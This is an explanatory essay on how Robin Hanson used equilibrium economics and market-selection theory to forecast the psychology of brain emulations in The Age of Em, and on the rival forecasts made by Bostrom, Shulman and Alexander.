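# Using equilibrium social science to forecast the psychology of future minds

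## What is being forecast, and by what method

A brain emulation, or "em", is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson supposed that emulations will one day be cheap and tried to work out what a society made up mostly of them would be like, including its wages, cities, law, families and the character of its inhabitants. Economists normally take people's personalities and values as given, but Hanson used the economics of a very competitive labour market to forecast which ones would become common. Whether to trust such a forecast is a question about method, mostly separate from whether emulations will ever exist.

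### What an emulation is

Hanson compares brain emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch what the program does and write a new one that does the same, or write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program without understanding it. Brain emulation applies the emulator approach to a person. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that it would take cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Engineers would not need to know how the cells together produce a thought. He guessed that the three technologies would be good enough within about a century.

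Hanson doesn't try to answer whether an emulation would be conscious or whether it would be "you". His forecast depends only on the emulation acting as the person would.

In his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes how an emulation would differ from a biological human. It has no natural body, so it needs no food and catches no diseases, and it can live in a virtual world where luxuries cost next to nothing. It still needs hardware, power, cooling and space, which somebody has to pay for. It can also run at different speeds. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so running one at a thousand times human speed costs about a thousand times as much per hour as running it at human speed, and it does a thousand hours of thinking in that hour.

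An emulation can be copied like any other computer file. A new copy starts with all the memories and skills of the original, then has its own experiences. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives the example of an emulated plumber. Every day a thousand copies of the plumber start up, each does one two-hour job, and then all but one end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off. After twenty years, the plumber remembers a life of leisure with two hours of work a day, even though more than 99% of the plumber's total running time went into plumbing.

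Most of the psychological forecast depends on copying being cheap, because an employer can then train one excellent worker and run a million copies. If minds were bodiless or very fast but could not be copied, employers would still have to hire whoever was available.

### Equilibrium, entry and selection

The economics starts from a pattern anyone can check in a supermarket. A person who knows nothing about the shoppers can predict that the waits at the open checkouts will be about equal, because people will join any clearly quicker line until it stops being quicker. When the staff open another checkout, its advantage lasts a minute or two. Nobody plans this, and the shoppers don't have to be especially clever or selfish, but enough of them have to notice the difference and be free to move.

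A competitive equilibrium is the same idea applied to a whole market, a state in which no buyer, seller or new entrant can gain by acting differently at current prices. Free entry means that anyone may add workers or firms as long as doing so is profitable. Human workers enter slowly because raising and training a person takes about twenty years, whereas adding an emulation takes a copy command and some spare hardware. As long as an emulation earns more than it costs to run, somebody gains by running another one, so Hanson concludes that pay would fall close to the subsistence wage, which for an emulation just covers the hardware, energy and space it needs.

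Hanson's argument moves from wages to minds by way of selection, in which minds that earn more than they cost grow in number and displace those that do not. This can happen without anyone's personality changing. If almost everyone would refuse to live as the plumber does, but a handful of good plumbers would not mind, copies of that handful could do all the plumbing. Hanson's claim is about which minds would be numerous, so it could be true even if most people today find the arrangement repellent.

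The prediction that supermarket queues will be equally long works well in large part because it holds whoever the shoppers are. Hanson wants to go further and predict what the future minds themselves will be like. To do that, he needs to know what makes a mind productive, which he can't work out from supply and demand alone.

### The method in four steps

His procedure comes down to this:

1. *Assume the technology.* Emulations are cheap to make, copy and run. They are also opaque: their owners can start, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down a mind, but they cannot redesign it. The exception is a limited set of "mind tweaks", small software changes that alter mood, drive or attention. Other kinds of artificial intelligence are still less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which keeps emulated workers in demand.
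2. *Assume weakly restrained competition.* There are many buyers and sellers for everything, governments regulate little, and nobody is in charge of the whole.
3. *Infer which minds and habits would be most productive.* Those are the ones that employers and investors would pay to copy.
4. *Fill in the rest from established findings about people.* Hanson goes through the academic fields one at a time, applies the standard result in each, and moves on when a topic gets complicated.

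The method produces a baseline scenario, one self-consistent picture of the future used as the reference point for variations. Hanson considers that exact picture very unlikely but expects it to be informative about many similar ones.

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) said he started from low-regulation competition because economists make their most reliable predictions there and because it gives them a reference point for judging interventions. He said he was not predicting an absence of regulation or of concentrated power. He similarly told Gizmodo that people should know what is likely if they do nothing before they decide where to intervene. On this reading, evidence that governments would step in makes the deduction less useful as a forecast but does not invalidate it.

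But in a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted at Econlib, Hanson also assumes that social systems will "mostly fail to prevent" outcomes that many people would lament, and he warns against overestimating anyone's ability to influence what happens. So the second step is partly a modelling convenience and partly a prediction about politics, and a critic can fairly ask for evidence for the prediction.

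### The predicted mind

The psychological forecast fits in a short table. The last column marks the kind of knowledge that each item mainly depends on.

| Predicted feature | Hanson's reason | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional ability; most emulations descend from the few hundred to a thousand most productive people | Employers can copy the best worker instead of hiring the next best | Economics |
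| A life centred on work, perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day | Pay near subsistence leaves little for leisure | Economics |
| Ease with ending short-lived copies | Minds that accept such jobs get copied more | Economics |
| A subjective age of 50 or more | Employers run workers at the age when they are most productive, which differs by job | Both |
| Intelligence, conscientiousness, grit, agreeableness, emotional stability; a tendency to be married, religious and an early riser | Productive people today tend to have these traits | Psychology |
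| Less lying and crime, more trust, a preference for peace over excitement | People tend to change this way as they get older | Psychology |
| Falling in love, arguing, gossiping | A copied brain keeps its human drives | Psychology |

The economic rows follow from cheap copying if the competition assumption holds, although the row about short-lived copies also requires that some capable people already feel the way it describes, or could come to. The trait list in the fifth row depends instead on correlations among present-day workers carrying over to a labour market unlike any that exists, and Hanson calls these "weak predictions" in his talk. A reader of the book could easily miss this difference, because the contents list Hanson posted before publication puts the section on the personal qualities of emulations in the part titled "Economics", one chapter after the section on wages.

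Some of the forecast fits neither label well. Hanson expects emulations to care more than people now do about honour, order, hierarchy and religion, and less about travel, leisure and variety. His reason is that he thinks poor farming societies held such values, foragers did not, and rich modern societies have been drifting back towards the foragers' values. Since emulations would be poor, he expects them to drift the other way. He therefore has two arguments for expecting emulations to be more religious, one from religion's correlation with productivity and one from its association with poverty, and either could fail without the other.

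### From the 1994 essay to the 2018 edition

Hanson made the core of this argument more than twenty years before the book, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay in the magazine *Extropy*. He used the older word "upload" and argued in openly Darwinian terms. If people pass on their values to their descendants, over enough generations the values that produce the most descendants should prevail. He thought this hardly matters among ordinary humans because the world now changes faster than such evolution can follow. But uploads could reproduce as fast as factories could make hardware, and a copy would inherit its parent's values far more faithfully than a child does, so evolution would have "caught up with a changing world".

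The mind Hanson predicted in 1994 closely resembles the one in his book. It is capable, will work for low pay, and values life even when life is hard. It spends nothing on frills that don't raise long-term productivity. It regards losing a recent copy as not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, a comparison Hanson was still using in his talk about the book. The 1994 essay lacks the book's long list of personality traits. By 2012 he was saying that profit-seeking firms would scan the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable workers, and in the 2016 book the list extends to marriage, religion and getting up early.

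A revised paperback followed in 2018. According to its new preface, which Hanson posted as *Age of Em Paperback*, it has 18% more words and 42% more citations, with new sections on topics such as slavery, motivation and what might come after the emulation era. He describes his "core obsession" as showing that detailed analysis of future scenarios is possible, by drawing as many reasonable conclusions as he can about this one. That aim helps explain why the economic argument has changed little since 1994, while most of the growth has been in detail from other fields. Objections to this detail may not affect the older argument, but nearly all of the book's conclusions depend on the competitive labour market.

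### Why emulations

Hanson could have applied the same economics to any machine that replaces human workers, but he chose emulations because, as he said in 2012, they "allow us to draw more conclusions". Emulations remember being human and have the usual human personality traits, so a forecaster can use what researchers know about people. If engineers designed a mind from scratch, a forecaster could still say something about its wages, but would have no comparable body of findings about what it would want or how it would treat its colleagues. Hanson's 1994 essay had already suggested that the emulation scenario was easier to foresee than most of the future.

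This is a fair reason to study emulated minds, but it has no bearing on whether they will ever exist. Hanson admits this in his talk, saying that he is looking for his keys under the lamppost, as theorists do everywhere. The advantage also depends on the opacity assumption in the first step. If engineers learned to rebuild emulated minds freely, findings about humans would be a much less useful guide, and the same competition that rewards a hard-working human mind might reward something even less human. Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, lists the opacity assumption among those he finds most uncertain. Hanson replies that brains are too complex for anyone to reorganise usefully at that stage, and he agrees that the forecast stops once people can.

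Even if one accepts Hanson's assumptions about the technology, there are three main objections to his method. First, the equilibrium may never arrive. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two of calendar time (far longer for the fast minds living through it), and conditions may keep changing before entry and selection have had their full effect. Second, governments, or emulations acting together, may restrict copying or keep wages from falling. Third, the predictions may be too specific to trust. As Anders Sandberg points out in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, each detail that makes a scenario more compelling also makes it less likely to come true.

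## How economic theory gets from cheap copying to a type of mind

Hanson's economic argument has to show that cheap copying leads to low wages, and then what kind of mind would earn those wages. The first step is close to textbook economics, but the second depends on a selection argument that economists have been trying to make precise since 1950, with mixed results.

### Why the wage falls to the cost of hardware

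Suppose, using invented numbers, that human engineers earn $50 an hour and that a computer able to run an emulated engineer at human speed rents for $2 an hour, including energy and space. Whoever runs the first emulated engineer makes a profit of $48 an hour, so somebody will run a second and a third. Employers fill their most valuable jobs first, so each extra engineer is worth a little less to them, and the wage falls. At $10 an hour, another copy still makes a profit of $8. Copying stops when the wage reaches $2, because a further copy would earn less than it cost.

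If every doubling in the number of engineers cuts the wage by 20%, the wage reaches $2 after about 14.5 doublings, when there are roughly 22,000 times as many engineers as at the start. There may not be enough hardware available at $2 for all of them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes people making copies until they have bid the price of computing up to the falling wage. The two might meet at $5 until manufacturers build more computers, but at either $5 or $2, the emulation has nothing left after paying for its hardware.

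In a passage of the book quoted at Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Very few could be enough, since one willing engineer can supply any number of copies.

He had put the argument into equations long before the book. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced an early version that covered both uploads and other AIs. In the fuller paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economy's output is

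Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents set how much each input contributes. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Investors will pay for a machine worker only if it returns as much as their other investments. If the machine costs P, the interest rate is I, and computer prices fall at a rate d per year, its yearly earnings have to cover the interest on P plus the value the machine loses as prices fall:

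wage = (I + d) · P

Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35%. With an interest rate of 5% (added here for illustration), a machine costing $10,000 has to earn about $4,000 a year. Two years later, a new machine costs $5,000 and the wage has fallen to about $2,000. The wage formula does not include output, so a boom increases the number of machine workers without raising their wage. On Hanson's numbers, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year and the number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year (45% plus 35%), so the wage per worker keeps falling.

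The model has an exception for humans, whose wages can keep rising with output if the owners of capital especially value being served by a real person. Something similar could happen to an emulation if buyers insisted on that particular mind and its owner limited the number of copies, since free entry would then fail for that mind.

More recent papers disagree about what would happen to human wages. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do all economically valuable work if given enough computing power. He finds that a person's wage ends up tied to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. He also proves that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could otherwise do better by forming a zone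 without AGI and producing what they used to. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that, because of diminishing returns, wages could plausibly fall too low for a human to live on.

Unlike the workers in this dispute, emulations have to rent the computing power they run on. If the wage for a job equals the cost of the computing power needed to do it, an emulation spends its whole wage on rent, however high that wage is. If other software can do the job with less computing power, the emulation cannot cover its rent. So the prediction that emulations would earn about subsistence is more robust than the prediction that human wages would collapse.

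### How a small advantage becomes a majority

Many kinds of mind could live on a subsistence wage, so the wage result doesn't determine which kinds would earn it. Hanson next argues, in the same Econlib passage, that most of the extra pay for ability would disappear. The smartest workers earn more today because they are scarce, and copying would end that scarcity. Employers who now hire few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more of them relative to janitors.

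A lineage is all the copies descended from one scanned person. Suppose two lineages answer customer queries, and every copy costs $2 an hour to run. Copies from one lineage answer 100 queries an hour, and copies from the other answer 105. Competition pushes the price of an answer down until the faster lineage just breaks even, at about 1.9 cents. At that price each slower copy earns about $1.90 an hour, almost 10 cents less than it costs to run, so its owner shuts it down. Shulman similarly concludes that once wages are near subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage would let a new lineage outbid the others for hardware.

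In an ordinary labour market, the slower worker would keep the job by accepting slightly lower pay. The faster worker has only so many hours, so it makes sense to leave some tasks to somebody else, a principle economists call comparative advantage. The faster emulation doesn't have this limit, because its owner can start another copy for $2.

The slower lineage disappears at once in this example because the faster one can expand without limit. If each lineage can grow only by reinvesting what it earns, the takeover is gradual. Suppose both spend all their revenue on running more copies, and one earns a fraction *s* more than the other for each dollar spent. Each round of reinvestment then multiplies the ratio of its numbers to its rivals' by 1 + *s*:

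ratio after *t* rounds = starting ratio × (1 + *s*)^*t*

The table applies this to a lineage that starts as one emulation in a million.

| Advantage per round (*s*) | Rounds to reach half the population | Rounds to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,390 | about 1,850 |
| 5% | about 283 | about 377 |
| 20% | about 76 | about 101 |
| 100% | about 20 | about 27 |

This arithmetic is only illustrative, because nobody knows what *s* would be for emulations, and a round could be any length of calendar time. The starting share matters less than one might expect. At a 5% advantage, a lineage that starts at one in a thousand needs 142 rounds, half as many as one that starts at one in a million. The takeover is also hard to notice early, because after 200 rounds at 5% the lineage that started at one in a million still makes up less than 2% of the population.

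### What the compounding depends on

The difference between the lineages has to be heritable, and copying largely ensures that it is. Copies would change with experience, but Shulman points out that an owner could keep a saved version and use it to replace working copies before they drifted far.

Copying a whole mind also copies traits unrelated to productivity. If the best programmer dislikes music, her million copies will dislike it too. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Hanson expects most emulations to descend from a thousand people or fewer, so some of their common traits could be accidents of who those people were. Economists would have no way to predict these traits.

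The earnings also have to go into more copies. Suppose a lineage is 5% more productive than its rival but puts only 90% of its revenue into expansion, while the rival puts in 96%. Its growth factor is proportional to 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945, against 0.96 for the rival, so it shrinks relative to the rival by about 1.6% a round. If outside investors pay for the copies, the investors' thrift matters instead of the emulation's. Hanson's growth paper allows for both arrangements, with machines that repay their own debts and machines that somebody owns outright.

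The standard of productivity must also stay stable. A 5% advantage in each of 100 rounds multiplies a lineage's relative numbers by about 130, but another 100 rounds in which the rival has the same advantage undo the gain. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, describes thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will have traffic without knowing anything about how the travellers think. But if the petrol moves to a different road, different travellers will get through.

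Which type of mind does best may depend on subtle features of the environment. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) models agents who differ in how they update their beliefs. Underconfident agents do better when the possible states of the world are about equally likely, because their beliefs stay moderate. Overconfident agents have a better chance of surviving when one state is much more likely than the others. So to forecast whether emulations would be bold or cautious, we would first need to know how predictable their economy would be.

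Finally, a forecaster has to know what range of minds is available. Alchian writes, "What really counts is the various actions actually tried", and the fastest runner in a race wins even if everyone is loafing. Similarly, the winning emulations would be copies of the best of the people who agreed to a scan. Hanson assumes that nobody can redesign an emulated mind, which limits the range to human minds plus a few tweaks.

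### What market-selection theory proves

Alchian wanted to keep economists' tools while dropping the assumption that firms maximise profits. He accepted that managers cannot use "maximise profits" as a guide to action when outcomes are uncertain. But he argued that profitable firms survive, even if they could have made more, and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers think. An economist can therefore still predict which kinds of firm will become common. Milton Friedman and others later claimed that competition would leave only firms that behave as if they maximised profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review the attempts to prove this and conclude that the claim holds in some economies and fails in others.

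One of the positive results is a theorem that closely resembles the compounding formula. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that can grow only from retained earnings. Each owner earns a marginal return R on investment and has a discount factor β, which measures patience (how much the owner values consumption next period compared with consumption now). For two owners *h* and *k*, if the running product of the ratios (β_k · R_k) / (β_h · R_h) from each period goes to zero, so does *k*'s share of the capital. So among equally patient owners, one who maximises profits drives out one who doesn't, as long as the maximiser's returns are consistently higher.

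Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a related result for economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. In these economies, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. For example, two investors might bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, each staking all their money every round and dividing it between heads and tails according to their beliefs. One correctly believes the odds are 60/40, and the other believes they are 50/50. On average, the accurate investor's wealth grows by about 2% a round relative to the other's, so it would go from a millionth of the total to half in about 690 rounds. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses a similar market, in which an investor whose beliefs are closer to the truth than anyone else's ends up with all the wealth.

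If these theorems apply, patient owners with accurate beliefs would end up owning an emulation economy, which gives some support to Hanson's description of the typical mind. But the theorems leave almost no role for other values. In the retained-earnings model, owners' tastes in spending have no effect on whether they survive. An owner who loves hierarchy and an owner who loves travel do equally well if they are equally patient and earn the same returns. In the complete-markets model, even attitudes to risk don't affect survival.

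There are several ways for the efficient or the rational to lose:

- **Bad luck.** Dutta and Radner, whose 1999 paper Blume and Easley discuss, showed that a firm maximising the expected value of its payouts to owners keeps only limited reserves. A long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. The decision rules that give the best chance of survival are different ones.
- **Moving prices.** When successful firms expand, they change the prices that made them successful. Blume and Easley give examples in which the economy cycles forever or behaves chaotically, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. A lineage of superb negotiators might likewise be worth less once everyone has hired them, in which case *s* could fall to zero well before they took over.
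- **Missing markets.** Suppose irrational optimists bid up the price of an asset. Rational investors see that the returns are now poor, so they save less and spend more today. That is the right choice for them, and it can drive them out of the market.

Missing markets also matter for the forecast because, as Blume and Easley find, people's tastes can affect whether they survive in the long run when markets are incomplete. The theory has a general answer only when markets are complete, and in that case most values don't affect survival. An emulation economy would presumably have incomplete markets, since it is hard to see how anyone could trade claims on every future mind and every future job.

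Later work has added more qualifications. In a study of asset prices, Blume and Easley show that the conditions they had found necessary for survival are not sufficient. Norman observes that the complete-markets results take the economy's true path as given, although people's beliefs may affect it. In the model in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether less rational traders persist depends on how the different types of trader affect each other and on which type faces more friction.

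In the 2002 model with a capital market, a firm's fortunes depend on those of the investors who favour it. If the same is true of emulations, the minds that spread will be the ones that investors *think* are productive. When markets are incomplete, investors who wrongly believe that early risers work harder will not necessarily run out of money, so they could keep funding early risers for a long time.

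### Where the preferences come from

Alchian's argument works because motives don't matter. That suits an economist predicting prices or output, but Hanson wants to predict the motives themselves. Two emulated plumbers might both work 12-hour days to the same standard, one out of love for plumbing and the other out of fear of being switched off. They would earn the same and their lineages would grow at the same rate, so the theory predicts hard-working plumbers but not their motives. Yet the two might vote and raise children differently, and react very differently to an offer of early retirement.

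Economists usually take preferences as given, which does little harm when everyone in the economy is human and tastes change slowly. Hanson's growth paper goes further and gives the machine workers no preferences at all. It models how humans choose between work and leisure, and how investors trade present against future consumption, but the machines' wage is the same whatever preferences the machines might have. So even if the wage result is correct, it isn't evidence about emulations' values.

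Formal models of how preferences evolve separate what people want from what makes their type more common. People act on their preferences, and the types whose actions bring them more money or offspring spread. Some preferences that look like a disadvantage turn out to help. Suppose a proud worker quits whenever an employer cheats her and loses $100 each time, while a meek worker puts up with it and loses $20. If employers can tell them apart, they might cheat the meek worker ten times a year and the proud one once, so the meek worker loses $200 and the proud one $100. If employers can't tell them apart, they cheat both equally often, and the proud worker loses five times as much. Whether pride spreads therefore depends on whether others can see it. Emulations' preferences might be unusually easy to see, since Shulman expects their owners to test copies exhaustively, put them in staged situations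 and inspect their software directly.

Preferences can also spread without any change in who gets copied. People pick up attitudes from those around them, and in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, agents who conform to the average belief have a lasting advantage, though other types survive alongside them. Someone with power over a mind can also change what it wants. Parents regularly do this with young children, often just by explaining things. The owner of an emulation could control everything it saw and rerun a conversation from a saved copy until the persuasion worked. If owners did this often, emulations' values would depend on what owners wanted and how far persuasion can go, both of which a model of competition between fixed types would leave out.

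Hanson has a reasonable answer. He doesn't need a general theory of where preferences come from, because emulations start with human preferences and competition only changes how common each one is. But he then needs to know which human preferences go with being productive. The theorems cover patience and accurate beliefs, but for marriage, religion or getting up early he has to rely on data about people.

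## Different minds deduced from the same competition

If Hanson's method is sound, other careful people who start from cheap copying and strong competition should predict roughly the same kind of mind, but so far they haven't. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes one outcome in which no human-like minds remain and another in which conscious workers do nothing but drudgery. Shulman argued in 2010 that groups of emulations whose members are willing to die for a shared aim would come to dominate the labour market. In his 2016 review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander expected employers to alter emulations until they had no thoughts or wishes apart from work.

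All three accept the economics of copying, and they got much of it from Hanson. Bostrom cites Hanson's 1994 essay, Shulman cites several of his papers, and Alexander was reviewing his book. Their disagreement is therefore more useful evidence than their agreement would have been, because it must come from what each of them adds to the economics.

| Author | Premises added to cheap copying and competition | Conclusion |
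|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Nobody can usefully redesign a brain; the most productive people alive are therefore the best minds available | Recognisably human workaholics |
| Bostrom, first scenario | Engineers can separate mental functions and sell them; specialised modules outperform whole minds | Networks of modules, possibly with nobody conscious |
| Bostrom, second scenario | Minds stay conscious, but play, humour and love no longer raise output | Conscious workers doing only drudgery |
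| Shulman | Copies that accept deletion are far more productive; saved states keep their motives identical | Self-sacrificing superorganisms |
| Alexander | Small changes to attention, sex drive and reward are easy to make and raise output | Workers incapable of caring about anything else |

### Bostrom's outsourcers

Bostrom supposes that researchers eventually learn to isolate parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Firms could then sell time on an arithmetic module or a language module. Modules that followed a common standard would work with more partners and earn more, so the market would move towards standards. An emulation could outsource its arithmetic, then its language skills, and finally hire an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Emulations that kept doing their own thinking might enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own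 cardigans, but more efficient rivals would outcompete them.

At each step the emulation must choose, like a manufacturer, whether to make a part or buy it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an emulation costs $2 an hour to run and that its thinking divides into ten functions costing 20 cents each. If a specialised module performs one of them for 15 cents, buying it in saves 2.5% of the total, which is enough for minds that use the module to take over eventually. But if translating between the module and the rest of the mind costs another 6 cents, the mind that does everything itself is cheaper. Bostrom mentions transaction-cost economics, which goes back to Ronald Coase's 1937 work on firms, as background to this question, but doesn't try to apply it.

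Bostrom gives the case against his own scenario. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need an executive module tailored to them. Standards would then be almost useless, and the most efficient unit could turn out to be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to be confident of this. Biological brains can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data directly to other brains, and human-type minds may be optimal only under those limits. Without those limits, the best design might be a single module, a vast colony of modules, or something as complex as a person but built quite differently.

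Hanson's forecast assumes that this won't happen during the emulation era. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson (2016) defended the assumption by comparing the brain to old financial software that survives only as object code, the form a machine runs, without the source code that programmers can read. He argued that even with dozens of such programs to study, it would be very hard to extract a generic financial system. Smigrodzki thought the comparison misleading, saying that brains are minor variations on one theme and organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles. He also pointed out that researchers can already move a limb using a few hundred electrodes and some signal-processing software, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson replied that this one result doesn't show that brains are more modular than most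 software, and that Smigrodzki didn't know how many principles were involved.

Hanson is right that the limb example is weak evidence, because replacing the connection between brain and arm is very different from extracting someone's judgement and selling it. But ignorance about how modular brains are doesn't favour Hanson either, since it also means nobody knows that they are too interconnected for Bostrom's market. Some outsourcing is uncontroversial, since people already leave arithmetic to calculators and remain people. The dispute is about which higher mental functions, if any, can be outsourced too.

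In Bostrom's second scenario, which doesn't require modules, the most successful minds of the future might do "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. They might not enjoy humour, games, art, sex and conversation, which people enjoy because the dispositions behind them were adaptive in our evolutionary past. Bostrom notes that human desires already don't maximize reproduction. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and very few men do. Biological selection corrects such mismatches slowly, but emulations could copy themselves almost instantly.

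Bostrom doubts that emulations would need wit and art as advertisements, which might otherwise help these traits survive. Like a peacock's tail, wit and art are hard to fake and so reveal qualities that others can't observe directly. But much display in nature serves sexual selection, and emulations reproduce by copying. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly, just as lenders now rely on bank statements more than on designer suits. Hanson also expects emulations to show off less than people do, because they would be poorer and know each other better. His predicted worker, with a 12-hour day and some time left for gossip and romance, is already fairly close to Bostrom's drudge. The two disagree about whether the gossip and romance are useful enough to justify the time they take.

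Bostrom says he is not claiming that either scenario will happen. He wants to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value, and he thinks we have no strong reason for or against assuming that such outcomes are the default. He starts from much the same premise as Hanson but concludes that the range of possible minds is wide. This challenges the method more fundamentally than a rival forecast would.

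He also separates two meanings of "outcompeted". Less efficient minds might run out of resources and die out, or they might become a smaller share of the population without declining in number. Hanson's forecast is about the typical emulation, so it requires only that their share shrink. Even if he is right about the majority, many leisurely, playful emulations could still exist.

### Shulman's superorganisms

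Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He thinks such groups would have several economic advantages over emulations who care mainly about themselves.

The simplest comes from copying a worker at the best moment of the day. Human output falls with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and stops during sleep. The group can save an emulation's state regularly and start a copy from its most productive point whenever a short task comes up. After the task, the group deletes the copy and uses the hardware for a fresh one. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose an ordinary emulation works half the time and averages 70% of its peak while working. It produces 35% of what a permanently fresh worker would, so replacing it with peak-state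 copies nearly triples output.

Unlike that one-time gain, gains from experiments in training can accumulate. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could use the same process to test software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave the subject impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some improvements would work only on the mind in which the group discovered them, so rival lineages could not simply adopt them.

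Shulman discusses trade secrets because developers need to recover the cost of these experiments. If an improved worker copies itself as much as it can, its wage falls to subsistence and the developer recovers little. Patents and copyright might help, but labour would be a much larger share of business costs than software is now, so the incentive to pirate workers would be enormous. Members of a superorganism could limit their own copying without a court to enforce it, because they all want the group to profit.

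Shulman doesn't think any exotic motive is necessary. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the question covers only a person's future versions, while a superorganism also needs its members to accept deletion for the sake of copies that branched off earlier. But some people would accept death for a cause, as soldiers do. Training could then strengthen whichever motive a lineage started with.

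Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He suspects that Shulman thinks of values as something like a small file, which a large mind can store anywhere using almost no resources. Hanson points out that in nature and in human organisations, values are much better integrated within one brain or one team than across a species or a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

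Shulman's remedy for drift is to delete each copy after a short time and start again from the saved version. Hanson objects that this also deletes what the copy learned. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind, and the single mind that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. If so, the generalist couldn't support itself in any job at subsistence wages, and Shulman's own argument about modest productivity advantages counts against him. A superorganism could keep a separate template for each job, but then it would have to keep the specialists loyal to one another as they diverged.

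Hanson also thinks property, contract and trade would secure most of the gains without any special loyalty. Before a copy is made, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for itself. Markets would favour minds that accept such deals peacefully, and those minds wouldn't need to be devoted to the group. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from other lineages, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort. Finally, evolution and culture have long adapted human minds to loyal teams, so making people even more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

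Hanson and Shulman hardly disagree about short-lived copies. In Hanson's book such copies do most of the work, at a saving of a factor of two or three, which is close to Shulman's estimate, but what they learn is lost. Hanson also grants that all the workers in some range of jobs would be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a little better. The two still disagree about whether a copy ends because it signed a contract or because it cares about the group more than itself. A copy that regrets its contract will try to escape, so somebody has to police it, whereas a devoted copy has to be kept devoted. Whichever arrangement is cheaper should spread, but neither author estimates the costs.

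Trade secrets are the weakest part of Hanson's case. A contract protects a valuable mind only if someone can detect and punish unlicensed copying, and his own book describes most emulations as living in fear of mind-theft. So superorganisms might be common where firms compete by developing better minds, and rare where the work is too varied for one template.

### Alexander's tweaks and the ascended economy

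Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can redesign an emulated mind from scratch. He focuses on the exception Hanson allows, mind tweaks. Many tweaks would imitate psychiatric drugs, but they could act on one small region of the brain and would have no body to harm. Researchers could test a tweak in a controlled trial on thousands of copies of the same person and restore any harmed copy from a backup.

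Alexander considers three changes to emulated minds. The first is suppressed sexuality, which Hanson suggests in the book that emulations may choose, since they don't need sex to reproduce. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he would expect it to happen about ten minutes after the era of emulations began. The second is a permanent, better-targeted version of a stimulant such as Adderall, which could leave workers unable to let their minds drift from the task. The third is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, which currently takes surgery but in an emulation would take a line of code.

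Alexander thinks a worker is worse off than a slave if the employer controls the code that determines what the worker finds rewarding. Hanson expects little slavery because free emulations would work for near-subsistence pay anyway, leaving little profit in owning them. But that argument doesn't rule out wireheading, because an employer with this control can remove even the worker's wish to do something else. Widespread refusal wouldn't stop it either, since Hanson assumes employers can copy the few people who accept a practice and ignore everyone else.

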